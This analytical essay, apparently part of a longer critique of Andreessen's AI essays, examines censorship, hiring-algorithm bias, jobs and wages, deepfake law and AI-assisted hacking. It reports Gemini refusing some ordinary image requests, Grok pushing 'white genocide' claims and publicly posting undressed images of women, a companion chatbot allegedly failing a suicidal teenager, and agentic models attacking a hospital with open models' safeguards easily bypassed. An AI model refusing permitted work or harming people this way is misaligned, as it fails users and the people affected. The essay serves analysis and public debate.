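The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows why this matters. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second program learns to predict their preferences, and the company then adjusts the model until it produces answers that score well. The procedure works the same way whatever the raters prefer. If a company tells them to mark down bomb recipes or jokes about the president, the model will produce fewer of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 paper by Ball and Hackemann, who study alignment methods, which argues that these methods can also enable censorship and manipulation. That is very close to Andreessen's worry.

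Krueger's distinction between intent alignment and value alignment answers part of the question. A system with intent alignment does what its user means, as a good translation app does, and the user supplies the values. A system with value alignment acts on somebody's idea of what is good. Most people would be content with intent alignment for most tasks, but it doesn't settle what the system should do when a request would hurt someone else or when the user hasn't said what they want. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor, the company's training has to determine what the doctor looks like.

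### Gemini's pictures

Andreessen's best example is Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, about three weeks after it became able to generate pictures of people, users found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and popes and American founders of the wrong race or sex. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range of people was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended.

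Andreessen wrote on X that the output was entirely intentional. That is hard to believe of the images of Nazi soldiers, which embarrassed Google. The company was trying to fix a real fault, since image generators tend to draw doctors and executives as white men by default. But it applied a rule that suits a picture of "a doctor", who could look like anyone, to historical subjects whose appearance is known.

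The episode still supports a good part of what he wrote in June. A small number of employees set a default for a very large number of users without telling them, and made the product less truthful in the name of reducing bias. But no government had ordered it, and it did not lead to broader restrictions. Users noticed within weeks, competitors offered other image generators, and Google withdrew the feature.

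### Officials and platforms

Government pressure is more serious because a government can punish a company that refuses. Andreessen's essay links to the Twitter Files (internal company documents that Elon Musk released to journalists) and a post by Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general. It also links to two federal statutes on crimes against civil rights to support his claim that some demands for censorship are "nakedly felony crimes".

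Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued the federal government, saying officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid and elections. A month after the June essay, a district judge largely agreed and restricted the government's contacts with the companies. An appeals court narrowed his order but concluded that the White House, the FBI and other agencies had probably violated the First Amendment.

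The Supreme Court threw the order out in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown a close enough link between the officials' conduct and an injury the court could remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and had begun to restrict some of the plaintiffs before the alleged pressure from officials. The majority did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that one plaintiff had standing and that the officials' conduct was plainly unconstitutional.

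The case therefore neither proves nor refutes Andreessen's account of social media. Other evidence suggests that the pressure was real, though nobody has shown that any of it was a felony. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden officials had pressed Meta for months to remove Covid posts, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions to remove posts were Meta's own.

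The same thing has since happened with AI, and some of the officials responsible are from Andreessen's side of politics. In July 2025 Bailey, who had carried on Missouri's suit against the Biden administration, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might break the state's consumer protection law. Two weeks later Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude and cited Gemini's images of popes and founders as an example, without naming Google.

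A government may set conditions for what it buys, and the order does not cover what companies sell to the public. But few companies want to maintain a separate model for one customer, so a rule for federal purchases may also affect the chatbots the public uses. China goes much further, and since August 2023 has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies can also steer a chatbot's political output without any government involvement. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

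These cases support Andreessen's worry more than his account of who is responsible. He blames a "small and isolated coterie" of American coastal elites, but people with very different politics want to control what AI says once they can.

### Whether the slope is inevitable

Andreessen's concession is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitability". If any system for restricting terrible content must grow into general censorship, then every country that bans child pornography is already heading toward general censorship. He would have to oppose those bans too, or admit that some restrictions don't expand. Alan Jacobs makes a similar objection in his notes on Andreessen's essay. He cites the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum*, which means that the possibility of abusing a thing is no argument against using it, and adds that otherwise we could have no laws at all.

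American law has at times loosened its restrictions on speech. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of socialists who had distributed leaflets against the military draft. Since 1969 it has let governments punish incitement only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Some social media companies have also cut back moderation. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut its moderation staff heavily, and in January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful posts. Andreessen could reply that these changes happened only because people fought for them. That may be true, but if so, opponents can resist the slippery slope toward censorship.

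A weaker version of the claim is quite persuasive. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2003 that a first step can make a second more likely, for example by making it cheaper. A company that has hired raters and written filters to stop one kind of answer can stop another at little extra cost, and an official who knows this has more reason to ask it to. This is a good reason to keep governments away from the content of answers and to make companies publish the rules they give their models, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is harmful.

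Jacobs complains that Andreessen's section on whether AI will damage society never addresses that question and instead discusses who wants to restrict speech. Jacobs is right about this. Andreessen offers no evidence that false or hateful output is harmless, though he could have cited researchers who think people exaggerate the effects of misinformation. But Jacobs goes too far when he concludes that Andreessen has no interest in social harm.

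He also notices that Andreessen treats "harm" as a suspicious word but promises every child an "infinitely helpful" tutor, as if everyone agreed on what helps. Andreessen has a partial defence, because the person who uses a tutor can usually judge whether it helps, whereas somebody else often decides that a post is harmful. This defence works only if the people affected by a system are its users.

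### Speech and decisions

Many of the harms AI ethics researchers study happen to people who never use the AI system involved. For example, a bank's software might give a loan applicant a low score, an insurer's might raise a price, or a police department's might pick out a face. The output leads to a decision about someone who may never see the output.

The usual case for free speech is, roughly, that people can ignore or answer speech they dislike, and that nobody is wise enough to be trusted to choose what others may hear. That case does not cover these decisions. A job applicant can't ignore a rejection, or answer a score she doesn't know about, and a regulator who requires an employer to treat her fairly doesn't stop anyone from hearing an opinion. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 2006, when it observed that Congress can ban racial discrimination in hiring. Such a ban may require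 an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but it still regulates hiring rather than speech. a16z itself has since said that civil rights law covers AI.

Some cases are harder to classify, such as scores that employers use in hiring. American courts have sometimes treated credit ratings and search rankings as protected opinions, and a company that sells scores might claim the same protection. Even if it succeeded, an employer who acted on the scores would still have to follow hiring law.

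Free speech also has limits when the words themselves are the harm. In April 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the Capitol riot. Meta settled in August and made him an adviser on political bias. Starbuck wanted a company to stop its AI from producing harmful output, and hardly anyone would call that thought policing. But Andreessen's argument is strong when the output is an insult or a contested opinion.

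Jacobs doubts that the people who worry about AI are the people who wanted speech codes, and gives Yudkowsky as an example. He is right about Yudkowsky, though trust-and-safety staff did move into AI companies. Treating a researcher who measures hiring software as a content moderator is also a mistake, because she isn't asking anyone to remove a post.

### Four million job applications

The best recent evidence on such decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as attention to risk and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees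 played from how random people in its database played. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications fell short, and recruiters probably never looked at most of them.

Bommasani and colleagues tested for adverse impact. In American employment law, a selection method has adverse impact when it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

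Whether the test covers each job separately or all jobs together matters a great deal. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 1.10 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
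| Both together | 120 of 200 | 108 of 200 | 0.90 |

The finance model fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures pass it. To check for chance, statisticians divide the gap between the two rates by the variation they would expect in samples of this size. With *p* as the overall rate for the finance job, 0.51, this is

*z* = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5.

Anything above 1.96 counts as significant, so the finance model fails on both parts.

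The real data resemble the example. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and an earlier study by pymetrics staff had reported no problem on that basis. But of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 failed. After a correction for failures expected by chance in so many tests, 82 remained, or 10.6 per cent. For white applicants the corrected figure was 0.5 per cent. Black applicants sent 25.87 per cent of their applications to positions that disadvantaged their group, and Asian applicants sent 14.74 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* estimates that 40,000 more applications from these two groups would have advanced if the software had recommended them as often as those from the most favoured group.

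The models analyzed how people played games, so none of this involved hate speech, or even words, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. If current employees play differently from Black applicants in some respect, a model can pick up the difference without any data on race.

The study has limits. Only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, and those who did may differ from the rest. The data end just as ChatGPT appeared, and the software was nothing like a chatbot. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether people with high scores do better work, which an employer could argue in its defence. They also did not test whether human recruiters would have been fairer. Defenders of hiring software can also point out that a model, unlike a recruiter, can be rerun repeatedly on the same applicants. This is a good argument for using software, but only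 if somebody outside the company can test it.

Shared software creates another problem. Someone turned down by a prejudiced recruiter can apply to another firm, but 42 of these models screened applicants for more than one company. Of people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Some of those people may have been weak candidates, but when the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each person got at least one recommendation.

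Results for newer systems are less uniform. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify it 81 per cent of the time. When AI screened the résumés, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. The applicants were invented, so nobody lost a job, but the experiment shows how a difference in wording, which looks like a matter of speech, can affect who gets an interview.

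### An arrest in Detroit

Statistics like these rarely identify a victim. If 40,000 more applications should have advanced, nobody can say which ones. An applicant also struggles to prove anything, because he sees only his own rejections. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports on a man who alleges that Workday's software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him, and it takes a lawsuit to find out what the software did.

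The case of Robert Williams is much clearer. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of Williams, who is Black. He was not in the shop when the watches were stolen. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

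Buolamwini and Gebru had warned about this kind of software error two years earlier, although they tested programs that guess a person's sex, and one arrest can't show how often such errors happen. Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone or put them in a photo line-up based only on a face-recognition match. The rules limit how officers use a match and don't restrict the software's output.

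## The claim that AI will not cost jobs or widen inequality

Andreessen's June essay focuses more on whether jobs will remain than on how hiring software affects who gets them. The third risk on his list is that AI will take all jobs, and the fourth is that the owners of AI will then keep all the wealth. He answers both with mostly standard economics, and these answers are probably the best-argued parts of the essay.

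### The lump of labour

In the text on a16z's website, Andreessen writes that people have feared for their jobs since the mechanical loom. He cites the panics over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and says that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

He blames the fear on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any job a machine does is one fewer for people. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. He quotes Milton Friedman's remark that human wants and needs are endless, and concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

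Andreessen is right about the fallacy. Around 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, but this decline did not leave the rest unemployed. The loom, however, is an awkward example for him to start with. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. The pay of handloom weavers fell by more than half. Their grandchildren were better off, but that did little to help weavers who lost their living in middle age.

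Endless wants also create demand for goods and services, but not necessarily for human work. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, although its economy had grown greatly. People have far better prospects than horses because they can retrain, own shares and vote, but the example shows that an economy can grow without needing more of every kind of worker.

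Andreessen considers the possibility that AI replaces all existing human labour. He writes that prices would fall almost to zero, and entrepreneurs would create new industries and employ "as many people and AI as they could". If AI then took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. He doesn't explain why entrepreneurs would hire people for the new jobs if AI could do them from the first day.

### Wages and productivity

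Andreessen argues that wages will also rise, because a market pays workers according to their marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker adds to a company's output. He reasons that if AI makes a worker more productive, her employer or a competitor will pay her more.

Most economists accept a version of this, except where workers have few employers to choose from. But pay depends on the value of the output, and new technology often lowers its price. Suppose a translator produces 10 pages a day at $40 a page and earns $400. Software then lets her produce 20 pages, but every other translator has it too, and the price falls to $10. She is twice as productive but earns only $200. If the price had fallen only to $30, she would earn $600. The outcome depends largely on how much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper.

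The best evidence for Andreessen's view comes from workplaces where AI assists workers rather than replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised their productivity by about 14 per cent on average, and by about a third among novices. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Barr (2026) also raised the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers would benefit most.

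### Comparative advantage and the 50-cent hour

In the October manifesto, Andreessen argues that comparative advantage would keep people in work even if AI were better at everything. David Ricardo developed the idea to explain trade between countries. A lawyer who types twice as fast as her assistant still gains by hiring him, because typing takes time she could spend on legal work. Andreessen concludes that in a properly free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

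The trouble is that comparative advantage says nothing about how well the work pays. Suppose an hour of AI costs $5 and does ten times as much as a worker does in an hour. An employer can then get an hour's worth of the worker's output for 50 cents, so no employer will pay more than that for the task. In general, if an hour of AI costs *c* and produces *k* times a worker's hourly output, the highest wage anyone will pay is

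*c* / *k*.

The worker would do better at a task where AI's lead is smaller. If AI is only twice as productive as he is at that task, he can earn up to $2.50 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore leaves him with something to trade, but $2.50 an hour isn't a living wage, and an employer who had to spend more than that on supervising him wouldn't hire him.

In a 2024 essay, Noah Smith gave the best reply to the worry that AI will take people's jobs. He pointed out that computing power is scarce, and an hour of it spent on one task can't be spent on another. If a drug company would pay $500 for that hour, anyone who uses it to answer the telephone gives up $500. It therefore makes sense to hire a person to answer the telephone as long as they charge less than $500 for the same amount of work.

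| AI's hourly output compared with the worker's | Highest wage if an hour of AI costs $5 | Highest wage if an hour of AI costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $2.50 | $250 |
| 10 times | $0.50 | $50 |
| 100 times | $0.05 | $5 |

Smith's argument is sound as long as computing power stays scarce. But if an hour of computing costs $5 to supply and sells for $500, companies will build more chips and data centres until the price comes down. Comparative advantage protects wages best when AI stays expensive, yet in the same manifesto Andreessen hopes to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", and his firm invests in the hardware that would help.

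He could answer that a low wage matters less when everything is cheap, and this is partly true. If the worker makes one chair an hour, and AI drives both the price of a chair and his hourly wage down to 50 cents, he can still buy one chair with an hour's pay. If AI is a hundred times better than he is at growing food, his 50 cents buys ten times as much food as he could have grown in that hour. But AI can't make more land in San Francisco, and a full month's work at 50 cents an hour would earn him about $80 for rent and everything else.

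Somebody would then have to make up the difference. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He does accept that markets should pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* recommends a basic income and a wealth tax if AI does replace most workers, partly so that people can still afford what AI produces. If they couldn't, that would be a problem for Andreessen's own cycle, which depends on customers having money left over. Owners of AI companies and land would still have plenty to spend, but they might not spend it on anything that requires many human workers.

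### Selling to everyone

Andreessen presents the fear of inequality as a revival of Marx's claim that the owners of the means of production would take all the wealth. He replies that an owner of technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. His example is Elon Musk's 2006 plan for Tesla, which was to build an expensive sports car, use the profits to build a cheaper car, and use those profits to build an even cheaper one. He adds that companies were already giving people state-of-the-art AI for free. In the manifesto, he borrows Andy Warhol's observation that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke.

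The prediction that AI would be widely accessible has held up well, since anyone with a phone can use a capable chatbot. But Andreessen also mentions that selling cars to the masses made Musk the richest man in the world, which shows that wide access to a product is compatible with very unequal wealth.

Andreessen also blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says governments have kept new technology out. A shortage of building permits, for example, would not explain why one person's income grows faster than another's, although high rents do hurt poor households most and AI might make tutoring or medical advice much cheaper.

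### What Nordhaus measured

Andreessen argues in the manifesto that the public gets most of the benefit from innovation, relying on Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2 per cent. The estimate comes from a 2004 paper on American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially capture about 7 per cent of the gain from higher productivity as extra profit, and that competitors then reduce this profit by about 20 per cent a year.

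If a discovery saves $100 a year, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while the saving continues. Over the life of the discovery, with later gains discounted, the innovator's share is 2.2 per cent. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found the innovators' share minuscule. The title presumably refers to an alchemist who learns to make gold and forgets that gold will then be cheap. Investors, like Marxists, can overestimate how much of the gain innovators keep.

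The estimate is good evidence that the makers of a technology don't usually keep most of its value, but much weaker evidence about inequality. Nordhaus divided the gains between producers and consumers, so a worker who loses her job to a machine is included only as a consumer who pays lower prices. He also counted only profits above the ordinary return on capital. Owners of factories and data centres earn that ordinary return too, and if production needs more machines and fewer people, their share of income can grow while innovators still keep only 2 per cent.

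The figure is also an average over half a century of inventions, most of which competitors could copy, and AI may turn out to be harder to copy. Even a small share of the gains from AI could be a lot of money. The world produces roughly $110 trillion of goods and services a year. If AI added a tenth to that, 2 per cent of the gain would be $220 billion a year, which might go to a handful of companies.

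### The boom so far

Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that AI, if allowed to spread freely, might cause "the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time". Such a boom should show up in productivity. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth in American output per hour at 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, revised this to 2.4 per cent. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

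It isn't clear how much of this growth comes from AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI, according to Eva Roytburg's Fortune article *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Federal Reserve productivity measure that accounts for equipment as well as labour and removes the effect of using either more intensively. That measure grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

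Building data centres also adds to the economy, though by less than the amount spent on them. GDP counts only what a country produces, so if a company spends $100 on servers and $80 of that pays for imports, GDP rises by $20. Using the American national accounts for the first three quarters of 2025, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that investment in AI and other computing gave demand an outsized boost but contributed less to GDP growth once they subtracted imported equipment.

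The boom Andreessen described had not arrived by the end of 2026. None of this refutes him, because factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors and companies may need years to reorganise around AI.

### Workers' share of income

His claim that technology pushes wages up is easier to check, at least over short periods. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than a third as fast as productivity. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 per cent.

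As a result, workers' share of income has reached a record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were on course to fall below half of the country's income over a full year for the first time since 1929. The bureau's measure, which covers only businesses outside farming, was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since 1947.

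AI can't have caused most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income, though the fall looks bad for Andreessen. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the share at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. ITIF, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, adds in *The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* (2026) that some of the income that didn't go to wages went to the government in taxes rather than to companies.

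The long decline is still a problem for the argument that pay follows productivity. Between 2001 and 2022 Americans adopted smartphones, cloud computing and online shopping, and productivity rose, yet workers received a shrinking share of what they produced. Most did get richer in absolute terms, which is all Andreessen strictly predicts about wages. He also predicts that technology won't concentrate wealth. The falling labour share is only indirect evidence against that, because it leaves out differences in pay between workers, and many workers own company shares through their pensions.

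### Entry-level jobs

If AI is replacing people, the effect should appear first among young workers in jobs that AI does well. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist workers.

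Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to allow for these factors by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firms, which helps but doesn't rule out every other cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records up to 2024 and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. Their results rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. The two studies are compatible if companies are mostly keeping the staff they have and hiring fewer beginners. Both studies also predate the agents that now do a day's programming unaided.

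Andreessen expects people to lose particular jobs and find others, so a drop in junior hiring doesn't contradict his lump-of-labour argument, but a lack of other jobs would. Hours worked across American businesses rose by only 0.2 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose by 2.6 per cent. That could be an early sign of growth without jobs, though slower immigration probably held hours down too.

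Barr had already raised that possibility in February. HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) reports that it was one of three outcomes he described, and that he warned it could leave many people "essentially unemployable", although current indicators pointed to gradual change. In the speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Barr said the labour market was stabilising after slowing the previous summer.

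It is too early to test Andreessen's boldest predictions, that employment will stay high at any level of technology and that replacing all human labour would lead to "a material utopia". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that many economists expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, while many AI researchers expect machines that can do nearly all mental work. If such machines are still some years away, the employment figures for 2026 could be consistent with both views.

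## The claim that existing law can handle misuse

Andreessen accepts only the last of the five risks in the June essay, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. In the text on a16z's website, he calls this a tautology "in some sense", because people have always used tools to hurt each other, starting with fire and rocks. He expects criminals, terrorists and hostile governments all to use AI.

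He doesn't think restricting AI would help. Governments can guard plutonium because it is scarce, but AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses or copy from open-source projects. In his view, only a world government that monitored every computer could stop it from spreading. He proposes instead to enforce existing laws, since hacking, bank theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are all crimes, and to use AI and other technology for defence. If people worry about fake videos, for example, engineers can build cryptographic signatures that show who made a recording and whether anybody has altered it.

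The contrast with plutonium holds for models that a company has already published, because nobody can recall the copies. But training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A government could therefore restrict the training of new models without monitoring every laptop. Andreessen himself relied on this scarcity when he argued that a hostile AI would struggle to get chips.

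### Sexual deepfakes

Andreessen writes that he knows of no proposed bad use of AI "that's not already illegal". A counterexample had been in the news five months earlier. In January 2023, a popular Twitch streamer accidentally showed his audience that he had been visiting a website that sold fake pornographic videos of women, some of them fellow streamers. One of the women, who streams as QTCinderella, wanted to sue but said lawyers had told her she had no case.

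American law on such videos was patchy at the time. Federal law had long banned sexually explicit fakes of real children, but no federal statute made it a crime to publish one of an adult. In 2022 Congress had given people a right to sue over the sharing of their intimate images, though it was doubtful whether this covered fakes. Virginia had made sharing such fakes a crime in 2019, a few other states had followed, and California let victims sue. Most states had done neither. Victims there could try harassment or defamation laws, which legislators had written for other purposes.

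Congress filled much of the gap with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025. Anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an adult without consent, including a realistic AI fake, now faces up to two years in prison. The maximum is three years if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Fast removal may matter more to many victims than a conviction. Elliston Berry, a Texas student who campaigned for the law, was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her, and it took her family months to get them off Snapchat.

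Andreessen had allowed for a law like this, because he added that if somebody identifies a new bad use, "we ban that use". His factual claim was wrong when he made it, but the law is consistent with his method. The method was also slow, since the federal ban came about seven and a half years after sexual deepfakes began to circulate widely in late 2017.

The removal rule also gives some support to his fear of censorship. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe, because the Act has no penalty for false requests. Before signing the Act, Trump told Congress that he planned to use it for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

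The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, had started to apply under the EU's AI Act. The American law punishes whoever publishes a picture, so it mostly doesn't apply to a person who makes one and keeps it, or to a company that sells the app. The EU ban applies to the seller, who is usually easier to find than thousands of teenage users.

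Nudification apps are a problem for the view that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of it alone, because they have hardly any other use. General-purpose products are harder to classify. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted many of the results in public replies. A prosecutor would have to decide whether the user or the company behind Grok had published the images.

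### Harms without a criminal

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the product had drawn him into an intense relationship and failed him when he talked about suicide. a16z had led a $150 million investment in the company in March 2023, three months before the June essay.

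Nobody in this case fits Andreessen's description of a bad person using AI. The user was the victim, and software can't be prosecuted. A prosecutor could investigate the company, but serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and it would be hard to show that any particular engineer or manager had one.

Garcia sued instead. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and allowed her to treat the app as a product, like a car with faulty brakes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Andreessen could fairly count this as existing law at work, even though all his examples come from criminal law. But a lawsuit comes after the death, and the settlement did not establish what the company had owed to a user in crisis. By then California had answered part of that question with a new law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express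 suicidal thoughts. Neither of Andreessen's two answers includes rules like this about how a company runs its product.

Criminal law would be even less useful against a hiring model that turned down too many Black applicants, as some of the pymetrics models did. In the United States, discrimination in hiring is generally a civil matter. An applicant can bring a claim of adverse impact without proving intent, usually against an employer who didn't build the model and may not know what is wrong with it. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such claims low priority. The law still allows them, but applicants now have to pursue them largely by themselves.

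### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Hacking should suit Andreessen's argument better than any of these cases. It is the first crime he mentions, it has been illegal in the United States since the 1980s, and defenders can use the same AI as attackers.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their networks, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model look for weaknesses and exploit them with little supervision. Its developers had meant it for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack its network to find faults. Andreessen argued that whatever makes AI dangerous in the wrong hands makes it useful in the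 right ones. That is true, but in this case attackers used a tool meant for defence.

The attackers needed little skill. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through something like a search box. The analyst added that many hackers use older open models, whose safeguards are easy to get round.

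*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies, most of which investigate hacks. Their figures for October vary considerably.

| Company | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% on a year earlier |
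| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41% on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents flat on a year earlier |

These companies sell help against hackers, so they have an interest in sounding alarmed. The figures don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, and Rapid7 found no rise in severe incidents. But the surge was probably real for many of them, because a company doesn't turn away paying customers for publicity. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

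All of these attacks were already illegal, but the law did not prevent them, partly because prosecutors can't reach many of the attackers. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the NCSC now traces most nationally significant incidents to hostile foreign governments, whose hackers can avoid arrest by staying at home.

The other reason is that the same law deters far less when attacks are cheap. Suppose one attack in a hundred succeeds and earns $10,000, which makes each attempt worth $100 on average. If an attempt takes $500 of a skilled hacker's time, it isn't worth making. If an AI agent can do it for $5, the criminal gains $95 per attempt on average and can make thousands of attempts. If only one attempt in 10,000 leads to a conviction, the punishment would have to seem as bad as losing $95 × 10,000, or $950,000, to deter him.

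Andreessen's second answer does better, because organisations could have stopped most of these attacks without any restriction on AI. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that the frameworks give a typical attacker no new abilities, so the risk AI adds to existing tools lies in speed, cost and persistence. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future tools may be quieter.

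But most of that good practice consists of old chores that don't involve AI, like installing updates and deleting forgotten passwords, and many organisations hadn't done them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap". A hospital that saves money on security keeps the whole saving, while its patients bear part of the loss when somebody steals their records.

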